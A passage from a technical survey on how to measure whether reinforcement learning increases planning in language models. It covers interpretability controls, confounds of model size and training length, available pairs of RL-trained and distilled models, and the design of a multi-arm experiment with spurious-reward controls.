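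Researchers also need to steer with random directions of the same length as the vector being tested, as Venhoff and colleagues did in their earlier experiment with QwQ. Shportko and colleagues steered with features reserved for the base model and found no effect, which confirmed that their code worked. But those vectors were zero in the RL-trained model by design, so the test could not rule out a general effect of disturbing the activations. If the base model does not respond to the vector being tested, researchers can steer it with a direction already known to work there to check whether the intervention itself is effective.

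Successful steering can also mislead. Kassem and colleagues steered a base model with a vector for a false baking fact, and the model endorsed the claim although it had never trained on the false documents. They interpret such steering as a test of whether the base model already has a capability, but the vector came from a comparison with the fine-tuned model and may itself have introduced the false belief. Similarly, inducing a plan in a base model with a vector from a reasoning model wouldn't prove that the base model could form that plan by itself.

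### Probes that are too weak or too strong

A probe may recover information that the model never uses, as Ma and Rui found for rhymes at the line break in most of their models. RL could make such information easier for a probe to read without changing its influence on the output, and a comparison of probe scores would then wrongly suggest stronger planning in the reasoning model. Researchers can detect this error by changing the information in both models and checking whether the later text changes.

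The ranking of two models can also depend on the probe's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can learn. In this invented example, a probe predicts which of four kinds of step comes next, so guessing would score 25%. For the control labels, the researcher assigns each distinct final word of the prompts one of four arbitrary labels and trains the same kind of probe to predict them:

| Probe | Base model, real labels | RL-trained model, real labels | Base model, control labels | RL-trained model, control labels |
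|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60% | 75% | 28% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 88% | 84% | 70% | 55% |

The RL-trained model scores higher with the linear probe, but the base model scores higher with the neural network. The control labels are arbitrary and have nothing to do with planning, so a high score on them shows how well the probe can memorise words. The neural network memorises them much better from the base model's activations. The RL-trained model has the larger margin over the control labels with both probes, at 48 points to 32 with the linear probe and 29 to 18 with the neural network.

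Even without a control problem, a linear probe and a stronger probe can disagree without either being wrong. The linear probe measures how well the next step can be read linearly from the activations, while the stronger probe can also recover it from a nonlinear encoding. If RL only makes existing information easier to read linearly, the linear probe's score will rise while the stronger probe's score stays the same. Reporting both scores, with control labels and several training runs for each probe, lets readers distinguish that change from an increase in the information the activations contain.

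## Small models and short reinforcement learning runs

A comparison can miss an effect of RL if the model is too small to plan or the RL run is too short to teach planning, even when the tool is sound and the two models are well matched. Several of the studies covered so far used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and some of their RL runs lasted only a few hundred steps. The effects of size are also hard to separate from those of training method, because developers tend to use RL on their largest models and distil the smaller ones.

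### What a null result in a small model means

Hanna and Ameisen found that planning in Qwen3 models increases with size. They also counted the planning features active just before each model output "a" or "an". The 14B model had many active whether its output was right or wrong. The 4B and 8B models had far fewer active when they were wrong than when they were right, and the two smallest models seldom had any.

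In the smallest models, a measure based on these features would be close to zero before RL and might well stay there afterwards, in which case the estimate of R would be about zero. That could be correct for a small model, but it would be weak evidence about a larger one in which RL has a mechanism to strengthen. The 4B and 8B models are more promising, since boosting their planning features made them choose "an" much more often. They have part of the mechanism but don't use it reliably, so RL might have a visible effect.

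Hanna and Ameisen suspect that small models rarely plan because planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent a future word and also learn, separately for each kind of task, how to prepare for it. It may do so only after it has exhausted simpler ways of reducing its loss. If that is right, the effect of RL on planning could also depend on model size, although they did not test this. Researchers could check by training the small model directly on examples that require a plan. If it learns to plan, its size is not the obstacle, and a null result after RL becomes more informative.

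### Which sizes the developers distilled

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *DeepSeek-R1* describe the same division between large and small models:

| Release | Trained with RL | Distilled from larger models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B (R1-Zero and R1) | 1.5B, 7B, 8B, 14B, 32B, 70B |
| Qwen3 | 32B, 235B | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 30B |

The Qwen team trained its two flagship models in four stages: SFT on long reasoning traces, many of them generated by the earlier model QwQ-32B; outcome-based RL; more SFT to combine a thinking and a non-thinking mode in one model; and RL on a broad range of tasks. For the smaller models, the team replaced all four stages with training on text generated by larger models, followed by on-policy distillation, with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B as the teacher for each token of the smaller models' own answers.

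The main reason was cost. Starting from the same distilled 8B checkpoint, the team compared further RL with on-policy distillation:

| Training of the 8B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 42.8% | |
| With RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than RL in a tenth of the computing time, so a developer who already has a strong teacher model has little reason to run RL on a small model.

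All the Qwen3 models in which Hanna and Ameisen traced planning features were therefore distilled. They had transcoders only for models of up to 14 billion parameters, and they used Qwen3-32B only in tests that did not need transcoders. Because all five smaller models were made by the same general method, a switch from distillation to RL can't explain why planning increased between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Extending the trend to 32 billion would mix distilled models with one trained by RL.

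One of the tests without transcoders suggests that the switch may not matter much. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models a subtraction problem about animals and supplied the wrong verb before the answer. The smaller models kept the correct number and wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The distilled 14B model and the RL-trained 32B model gave the correct number much less often, apparently because they tried to make it agree with the verb. This is one similarity in behaviour, and it doesn't show that the two models work the same way internally.

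Hanna and Ameisen also turned off the models' thinking mode so that they would answer directly. In its first RL stage, the Qwen team trained the flagship models to reason at length, and it added the non-thinking mode later through SFT. Qwen3-32B scores 81.4% on AIME 2024 with thinking and 31.0% without it. Even a circuit study of the 32B model could therefore miss an effect of RL if it used only the non-thinking mode.

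On-policy distillation complicates the idea that RL pushes a model to plan by making it continue from its own mistakes. The student also continues from its own text, but it receives no reward for a correct result. If it writes "a" when the next word should be "accountant", a teacher that plans will give "an" a higher probability, so training corrects the student at that token. Some of the planning in the smaller Qwen3 models could come from these corrections, and some from pretraining.

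Later releases may be even harder to classify. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers models that process images as well as text, describes SFT, then distillation from a stronger teacher, then RL. A model's size does not indicate its training method in such a pipeline.

### RL on smaller models

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek first tried RL on a 7B model and a 16B model, and that neither made meaningful progress on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and could not use the extra reasoning. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after moving to 32B, 230B and 671B models, and it advises anyone testing RL on a base model to start with a sufficiently large one.

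DeepSeek's own results include an exception, a model built on the mathematics-specialised Qwen2-Math-7B that reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps of RL. The instruct version of Qwen2-Math-7B scored 7.9%, but RL did not start from that version, so the difference does not measure the gain from RL. The result still suggests that 7 billion parameters can be enough for RL to work when the parent model is already good at mathematics. DeepSeek chose this parent because it was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and so was unlikely to have learned from reasoning traces.

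The developers also compared RL with distillation at 32 billion parameters, using the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, more than 10,000 steps of RL | 47.0% | 91.6% | 40.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |

Two models with such different abilities may differ internally because one solves more problems, regardless of how it was trained. Their scores are close on MATH-500, so it would be a better source of test questions than AIME. However, DeepSeek's list of released weights includes neither Qwen2.5-32B-Zero nor the 7B model trained with RL, so anyone who can't run R1 is left with the distilled models. Even in 2026, Hu and colleagues mentioned GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and other large reasoning models when introducing their research, but studied a 7B distilled model.

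### How long the RL run lasts

A large model can have a short RL run, and a small model a long one. These four runs show the range:

| Model | Size | Start of RL | Steps | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 671B | Base model | 10,400 | 15.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | 7B | Base model | about 10,000 | 22.3% at the end |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | After SFT | 170 | 70.1% → 85.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | After SFT | 100 | 12.9% → 14.2% |

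The number of steps alone is a poor measure of the amount of training, because the number of answers per step varies between runs. R1-Zero's training used 512 answers per step, about 5.3 million in total. The Qwen team used a large batch and many answers per question, so its 170 steps may represent much more training than 170 steps would in a run with smaller batches. Runs would be easier to compare if papers reported the total number of answers, their maximum length and the KL divergence from the parent model.

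The last row, from *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), shows that a short run can leave accuracy almost unchanged. With eight attempts at each of 30 questions, the model gave about three more correct answers out of 240. But the share of answers in the expected format rose from 61% to 85%, and the average length fell from about 21,800 to 16,900 tokens. The model had already gone through 15,000 steps of SFT. Comparing its internals before and after RL would mostly measure changes in formatting and length, as it would for the 600-step run by Du and colleagues.

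Some changes appear only late in a long run. In R1-Zero, the word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. The model's accuracy on easier MATH benchmark problems levelled off early, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run. A study of planning that used only easy problems could therefore miss whatever later training added.

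These changes may not have needed so many steps. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. Use of "wait" surged at about the same time, so the higher limit may have contributed as much as the earlier training. Raising the limit early in one run and late in another would separate the two effects.

NVIDIA's ProRL team (2025) argues that prolonged RL can lead a model to solutions that the starting model does not find even with many attempts. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder found no new features in a 1.5B model produced by this kind of long run. Because that run started from an R1 distillation, solutions that are new to the starting model may not be new to its teacher.

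### Tasks with many actions

Most of these runs rewarded answers to mathematics problems, which may be a weak test of whether RL favours planning. A model can usually correct a wrong step in its own solution by generating a few more tokens. When a model uses tools, however, an early action may delete a file or use up one of a limited number of turns. Preparing for later steps should then raise the chance of success more than it does in mathematics, so an outcome reward is more likely to reinforce it.

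There are two reasons to doubt this. Tools return results, so a model can do well by reacting to each result instead of planning ahead. Zhu and colleagues' finding that multi-turn RL mainly helped a model recover from mistakes is consistent with this. The reward is also less informative in longer tasks. If an attempt with 50 actions fails because of the last one, standard GRPO still penalises the 49 good ones, so training may need many attempts to identify the useful early choices.

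The final RL stage of the Qwen3 flagships included complete multi-turn tasks with feedback from real environments. During this stage, Qwen3-32B's thinking-mode score on the team's own tool-use test rose from 70.4 to 85.5, while its AIME 2024 score hardly changed. But the stage also covered more than 20 kinds of task, and some of its rewards came from a model trained on human preferences. Comparing checkpoints from before and after this stage would therefore mix the effects of outcome rewards and chat tuning.

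The closest interpretability work does not yet cover plans that span many actions. Shportko and colleagues measured only whether their model named a correct tool, which is a single choice, and Zhu and colleagues compared actions, not internal states. Longer tasks also need different methods, because a goal may influence many actions without determining any one word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest finding a direction in the activations that represents an action, such as refusing a request, and tracing the circuit that leads to it. They note that few researchers have tried this.

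### Inside DeepSeek-R1

The interpretability company Goodfire has trained two SAEs on the full 671B R1, one using a custom set of reasoning texts and the other using a large mathematics dataset. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes features for behaviours such as backtracking and reports two surprising results from steering.

Steering R1 produced two surprises. First, steering failed if it began with the first token of the chain of thought, and worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay". The researchers suggest that this opening was so common in R1's training data that the model treats it as part of the prompt. Second, steering some features too strongly made R1 return to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. The researchers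 speculate that the model detects its own confusion and corrects itself.

Goodfire describes both effects as early observations, not investigated systematically. It had not seen them in non-reasoning models, but it reports no SAE or matched steering test on DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1's base model. The cause could therefore be RL, SFT or something about this very large architecture. SFT seems the most likely source of the first effect, because DeepSeek used it to give R1 a conversational style of thinking. Testing R1-Zero, which skipped SFT, would be a useful check on this.

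If a researcher compared R1 with a base model by steering both from the first token, R1 might not respond to the steering even if it had the mechanism. The test would have to start steering at several points in each model's answer.

Few groups can run R1 for such a test, so Goodfire also published a database of the texts that most strongly activate each feature, according to its model card *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*. Others can use the database to study what the features respond to, but not what happens when someone changes them.

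### The case for small models

Thorough checks of interpretability tools are much more practical on models with 1 or 4 billion parameters than on one with 671 billion. Hanna and Ameisen estimate that their experiments take about one day on a single high-memory graphics card and can run, more slowly, on a card with 40 GB. But their transcoders already existed, and Ma and Rui describe training new ones as effectively a second training run. Each additional checkpoint or random start requires more computation.

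R should also be an average over repeated RL runs, so one large run is not enough. Ten runs like the Qwen team's at 8 billion parameters would take about 179,000 GPU hours, compared with the 101,000 that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero. The two teams may have used different hardware, but repetition takes a lot of compute even at 8 billion parameters. Smaller models and shorter runs make it practical, though a short run may end before planning changes.

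If RL reliably strengthened a plan representation in a 4B model, and a matched control trained without the reward did not change in this way, that would show that an outcome reward can have this effect. A null result would need more support, such as evidence that the model could learn the plan by other means and that the run was long enough to improve its reasoning. Repeating the same RL recipe at several sizes would then show whether R grows with model size. Researchers can't learn this from existing releases that switch from distillation to RL as size increases.

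## Existing model pairs and what each holds constant

The most useful sets of released models include an RL-trained, a distilled and a chat-tuned model that all come from one parent checkpoint. With such a set, a researcher can check whether a change in planning appears only after training on an outcome reward. The table lists the main candidates. The names Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, SimpleRL-Zoo and FIPO each refer to both an RL recipe and the models trained with it.

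| Parent | RL only | Distilled | Chat-tuned | Public checkpoints and data | Main confounds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, SimpleRL-Zoo, FIPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Final weights and RL questions | Prompts, amount of training, teacher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SimpleRL-Zoo | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Final weights and RL questions | As above |
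| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Final weights and RL questions | As above, and the parent's habit of writing code |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Final weights and RL questions | As above, and a large gap in ability |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B) | R1-Zero | None | DeepSeek-V3 | Final weights | Format reward, reasoning traces in pretraining |
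| Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 RL-Zero | SFT stage of Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct | Checkpoints from each stage and training data | Thinking traces in mid-training |
| MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-SFT | None | Final weights | Synthetic reasoning data in pretraining |

### The descendants of Qwen2.5-32B

Qwen2.5-32B has the fullest set of descendants. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest reward, giving 1 for a correct answer inside the required tags and 0 for anything else, with no KL penalty. It used PPO, which trains a second network, the "critic", alongside the model to estimate the final reward at every token. Here that estimate amounts to the probability that the answer will be correct.

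*DAPO* (2025) describes a modified GRPO with a reward of +1 or −1 and a penalty for answers longer than 16,384 tokens. It also filters out questions that the model always or never answers correctly. Plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, and the full recipe reached 50%. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), Zeng, Huang and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO on ten base models, including this one, with about 8,000 questions each. In March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot team published FIPO, which adjusts the credit for each token based on how the rest of the answer develops.

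| Descendant of Qwen2.5-32B | Training | Training set | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | PPO | 129,000 questions | 48.1% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Modified GRPO | 17,000 questions | 50% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-32B | GRPO | about 8,000 questions | 27.2% |
| FIPO-32B | Modified GRPO | the same 17,000 as DAPO | 58% at its peak |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on DeepSeek's data | about 800,000 texts | 72.6% |

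The four RL-trained models range from 27% to 58% accuracy, so RL on this parent has no single effect even on accuracy. The amount of training also varies, and the order depends on whether one counts steps or answers. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B had 1,200 steps with 8,192 answers each, or about 9.8 million answers. *DAPO* reports half as many steps as DeepSeek's own RL run on this parent, which would put the DAPO run at about 5,000 steps. At 512 answers per step, that makes about 2.6 million answers, not counting those the filter removed.

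This set is well suited to testing whether a change in planning recurs across RL recipes. If the change appeared in all four RL-trained models but not in the distilled or instruct model, the details of any one recipe would be unlikely to explain it. DAPO and FIPO have the same parent model and training questions, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the algorithm.

The set is less useful for separating the effect of the reward from that of the teacher's text, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned from different questions and a far larger teacher. The prompts also differ; for example, Open-Reasoner-Zero uses a version of DeepSeek's R1-Zero template with extra instructions about where to put the answer. The Qwen team has not published the parent model's pretraining data, so outsiders can't check how much worked reasoning it contains.

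The chat-tuned model was also trained with RL, though of a different kind. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the Qwen team tuned its Qwen2.5 instruct models with DPO on 150,000 preference pairs and then with GRPO, using a reward model that scored truthfulness, helpfulness and safety. All of this counts as C in the notation of the first section.

SvS-32B was trained with outcome-based RL after chat tuning. RLVR-SvS's *Model Card for SvS-32B (from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct)* describes training on DAPO's questions and 8,000 others. Comparing the base, instruct, DAPO and SvS models would give a rough idea of how chat tuning alters the effect of RL, although the two RL recipes differ.

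QwQ-32B's parent model is less clear. Venhoff and colleagues pair it with Qwen2.5-32B, but NVIDIA's *qwen / qwq-32b* says only that it is based on Qwen2.5, which could mean the base model or the instruct model. The parent term P may therefore not be zero.

### Checkpoints behind the names

Two models with the same name can have different weights. According to Qwen Pilot's *FIPO_32B*, the first upload was an intermediate checkpoint, which the team later replaced. Open-Reasoner-Zero's weights may also have changed. Its model card *Open Reasoner Zero 7B* (2025), from the first release in February, reports that the 32B model was trained for a thirtieth as many steps as DeepSeek's run, and offers 57,000 questions. The later paper reports a tenth as many steps and 129,000 questions. Researchers should record the exact revision they download.

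Intermediate checkpoints are also scarce. Hu, Zhang and colleagues report that around step 680 of one training run, reward, answer length and the length of correct answers containing words such as "wait" all began to rise faster. Comparing the model just before and after that point might show what changed inside it, but the developers' model list, *Open Reasoner Zero*, has only final models.

It does include the critics for all four sizes. Each critic started from the same base model as the RL-trained model and learned from the same answers, but only to predict whether they would be correct. If a planning feature grew stronger in both networks, learning to predict success might be enough to strengthen it. If it grew stronger only in the RL-trained model, that would suggest the cause was training the model's own choices. The critic's different output and higher learning rate would still complicate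 the comparison.

### Distillation followed by RL

The Qwen2.5-14B set can help estimate the interaction between distillation and RL. Open-Reasoner-Zero's *Open Reasoner Zero* (2025) announces a model made by applying the team's RL recipe to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. With the parent, the distilled model and the SimpleRL-Zoo model, this gives all four combinations of distillation and RL. The interaction is

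I = [M(distilled + RL) − M(distilled)] − [M(RL) − M(parent)]

A positive value means RL strengthens planning more after distillation than before it. But the two brackets involve different RL recipes, with different algorithms and questions, so the value would also include the effect of that difference.

Xiaomi's MiMo-7B series holds the developer constant. It includes a base model and three models trained from it, one with RL alone, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by RL. The series is smaller, though, and Xiaomi included synthetic reasoning data in the base model's pretraining.

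### One recipe on ten parents

SimpleRL-Zoo's main advantage is its range of parent models, which come from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families and have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for all ten and rewarded only correct answers. But they gave weaker models simpler prompts and easier questions, because those models became unstable with complicated prompts and failed to learn from questions that were too hard.

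How RL changed a model's written answers depended strongly on the parent model. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label reasoning behaviours in the answers. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, these behaviours were common before RL and changed little. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking appeared in almost none of the answers before RL and in about half afterwards. In the two smallest Qwen models, setting subgoals became four to five times as common, though this measures only written planning.

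Mistral-Small-24B may be a better test case than the more popular Qwen models. RL changed its behaviour a great deal, so there should also be detectable changes in its internals. The RL-trained model kept a lead of 13 to 30 points over its parent when both had up to 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues found that other base models caught up with their RL-trained versions. Mistral-Small-24B is missing from the table because it has no distilled counterpart in the R1-Distill family, so it can't be used to separate the effect of the reward from that of the teacher's text.

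Qwen3 has a different advantage, which is that a researcher could start from known features. *General-Reasoner* (2025) describes RL applied directly to Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models of up to 14 billion parameters. The Qwen team's own Qwen3-14B was trained from the same base model by distillation, and it is one of the models in which Hanna and Ameisen traced planning features. A researcher could look for those features in the RL-trained model. The existing transcoders were made for the distilled model, so the researcher would first have to check how well they fit the RL-trained one.

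### DeepSeek-V3-Base and Olmo 3

DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero form the largest pair by far. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's training gave equal weight to a reward for accuracy and a reward for putting the reasoning inside tags. The KL penalty did little to keep R1-Zero close to V3-Base, since DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero can show what long RL does to a very large model, but the base model has no purely distilled descendant to compare with R1-Zero. R1 comes from the same base model, but DeepSeek does not list R1's intermediate versions among the released models, so outsiders can't separate the effects of the SFT stages from those of the RL stages.

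Olmo 3 is smaller but much better documented. A researcher can estimate R in two ways, by comparing the 7B base model with Olmo 3 RL-Zero or by comparing Olmo 3 Think just before and just after its RL stage. The first comparison starts from a base model, and the second from a model that has already had SFT and preference tuning. The Allen Institute trained separate RL-Zero models on different domains, including mathematics and code, so a researcher can also check whether an effect depends on the kind of task.

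Because the training data are public, researchers can search them for the reasoning traces that the base model saw. They can't use the released models to measure the effect of RL on a parent that saw no such traces, since RL-Zero started after mid-training. For that, they would have to run RL themselves on a checkpoint from before mid-training. The SFT and RL-Zero models also learned from different prompts, so comparing them does not separate the effect of the teacher's text from that of the reward.

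### Training matched models on the same questions

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (September 2026) compared RL and distillation much more directly in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They were studying whether AI companies can stop competitors from copying their models' reasoning, and first needed to know which method works better. For each of eight base models, they used the same questions and prompts for both methods. The teacher, usually Qwen2.5-14B after SimpleRL-Zoo training, wrote one solution per question.

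These are the average accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Parent | Before training | RL | Distillation | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 40.3% | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 64.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 72.6% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.1% | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 79.3% | 84.7% | |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 14.7% | 13.5% | 21.5% |
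| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 24.3% | 19.8% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 64.7% | 36.6% | |

RL did better than distillation on seven of the eight parents. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, often answers by writing Python code and then inventing the output. RL reinforced this habit because the answers were often correct. Distillation removed it because the teacher did not write code. Comparing the internals of the RL and distilled versions of this model might therefore mostly show the difference between code and prose.

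Most of the Qwen pairs are useful for interpretability because the two models in each pair score similarly. The RL and distilled versions of Qwen2.5-3B differ by one point and those of Qwen2.5-7B by about two, so a difference in their internals is less likely to come from one model solving more problems. The teacher's solutions were also fairly short, which reduces the problem of matching positions in answers of very different lengths.

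The results also show that distilling a model first can change the gain from RL differently in different models. RL added 4 points to Gemma when applied directly and 8 after distillation, but it added 30 points to Qwen2.5-1.5B directly and only 4 after distillation. For Llama-3.2-3B, the table implies gains of 22 points directly and 11 after distillation. However, another table in the paper lists the untrained Llama model at 12.1% instead of 2.2%, which would make the two gains nearly equal.

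Some of the other numbers also need checking. RL's largest advantage is on Llama-3.1-8B, where the average includes a MATH500 score of 59.0% for a SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoint. Zeng and colleagues, who trained that model, reported 23.0%, although the two papers give similar scores for the model it was trained from. If the lower figure is right, RL and distillation were about equal on that benchmark. The average may also count similar questions twice, because the benchmark that Javaheri and colleagues call "Minerva" seems to be the larger MATH dataset from which MATH500 comes.

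The result may not extend to teachers that write long solutions. When Javaheri and colleagues used Qwen3-14B as the teacher for Qwen2.5-7B, the student's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 54.4%. They limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so the student may have learned to write solutions too long to fit. They also compared existing 32-billion-parameter models, and DAPO scored 93.6% to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's 91.4%. On the harder AIME 2024, the models' developers report a much higher score for the distilled model.

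The design does not match every aspect of training. The RL-trained model learned from several answers to each question, whereas the distilled model trained on one solution per question in a single pass. The main experiment did not filter out wrong solutions, so the distilled model trained on some of those too. The teacher had also learned from outcome rewards, whose influence counts here as part of T.

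Javaheri and colleagues show that matched training of small models needs little hardware. They used four A100 or H100 graphics cards for RL and stopped at 3 billion parameters for lack of computing power. At 7 and 8 billion, they did the distillation themselves but used SimpleRL-Zoo's existing checkpoints for the RL side. Shi and colleagues trained both sides at 7 billion, so some academic groups can train a matched pair of that size. Javaheri and colleagues have published most of their code, but their reproducibility statement does not mention trained weights, so anyone who wants to study these models may have to train them again.

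## An experiment that would isolate the outcome reward

Comparing a matched pair of RL-trained and distilled models can show that the two kinds of training have different effects, but not which part of the RL run caused the difference. Besides receiving a reward, a model in RL practises one type of question, continues from its own text and adopts an answer format. To separate these influences, researchers would have to train several copies of one parent checkpoint, varying one influence at a time.

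### The arms and what they identify

| Arm | Training given to the copy |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Outcome-based RL |
| C | The same RL, but with a random or format-only reward |
| D | SFT on B's correct answers |
| E | SFT on a stronger teacher's answers to the same questions |
| F | Chat tuning |
| G | Chat tuning, then the same RL as B |

If each letter also stands for the average planning score M in that arm, the contrasts are:

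| Contrast | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| B − A | The whole effect of the RL run on this parent |
| B − C | The effect of rewarding correct answers in particular |
| B − D | What RL adds beyond the text it leads the model to write |
| E − D | The effect of the teacher's text compared with B's |
| (G − F) − (B − A) | Whether chat tuning alters the effect of RL |

The first contrast is R as defined at the start. The others help explain where R comes from and how it relates to distillation and chat tuning. The parent's pretraining data should be public so researchers can search it for reasoning traces and test questions.

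### Rewards that ignore correctness

Arm C plays the part of a placebo. It may seem unnecessary, since a reward unrelated to correctness should teach a model nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before RL:

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
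|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Much of the gain came from the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before RL, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, and those answers were correct far more often than the rest. Random rewards raised the share to about 95%. Without RL, making the model open with a sentence about using Python also raised its accuracy by 15 points.

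Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of the coin flip to clipping, which limits how much one GRPO update can change a token's probability. They argue that this limit favours tokens that already have a high probability under the model. The effect also depends on the model family. OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and random rewards generally failed to help Llama models. A researcher who compared only arms A and B on Qwen2.5-Math-7B could therefore attribute internal changes to rewarding correct outcomes, even though a coin flip would also produce them.

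Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggest instead that the model had seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model reproduced none. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Like Liu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only restored the accuracy the model had without a chat template.

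Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran RL on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, using newly generated school-style arithmetic problems. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of them. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards gave an average gain of 26.8 points. This gain was unstable, and the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points across twelve mid-training checkpoints.

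These findings may be compatible with those of Wu and colleagues. Mid-training included data aimed at particular tasks, so OLMo 2 may have learned this type of problem without having seen the exact questions. A single run can also miss the effect, since four of the eight runs at the best checkpoint produced most of the gain.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a third account, which emphasises the starting model's accuracy, because a model that is usually right less often earns a random reward for a wrong answer. Mao and colleagues tested this by training two checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint still gained more, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain the difference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, treats the question as open.

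The experiment can leave this dispute open, but it needs a parent on which correct and random rewards have clearly different effects. The last OLMo-2-7B checkpoint before mid-training meets this requirement, at least for arithmetic.

GRPO learns nothing from a question when all the answers to it earn the same reward. If coin flips set the rewards for arm C's 16 answers, this would almost never happen, so C would learn from questions that are too easy or too hard to affect arm B. Researchers can avoid this by marking C's answers for correctness and then shuffling the marks among the answers to each question. The share of rewarded answers then equals C's accuracy on the question, but the rewards don't depend on which answers are right.

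A format-only reward has the opposite problem, because training stops once every answer has the right format. It is still useful for testing whether learning the format accounts for the change in planning, so a full experiment would include both versions of C.

Researchers should also report every random-reward run, not only the best one. Mao and colleagues prove that independent random rewards carry no information about correctness, but they assume that nobody uses correct answers to decide when to stop or which run to keep. Picking the most accurate of eight runs would break that assumption.

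### How much text the supervised arms read

Arm D is trained on the text that RL produced but receives no reward. If it plans as well as B, the reward can affect planning only through that text. The B − D contrast is also relevant to Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that RL favours planning because the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which arm D never does in training.

The result may depend on how much of B's text D is trained on. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned copies of the base model on answers from either the RL-trained model or a stronger one, Qwen3-14B. With one correct answer per question, both fine-tuned copies did about as well as the RL-trained model in mathematics but worse on 12 general reasoning tasks. On those tasks, the copy trained on the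 RL-trained model's answers did better than the copy trained on the stronger model's answers.

But the RL-trained model had learned from eight answers per question. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct answers as the model had seen during RL, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL on the general tasks. SFT did as well as RL or better once they added about 98,000 wrong answers to match the total seen during RL. They suggest that the wrong answers helped because many contain correct intermediate steps.

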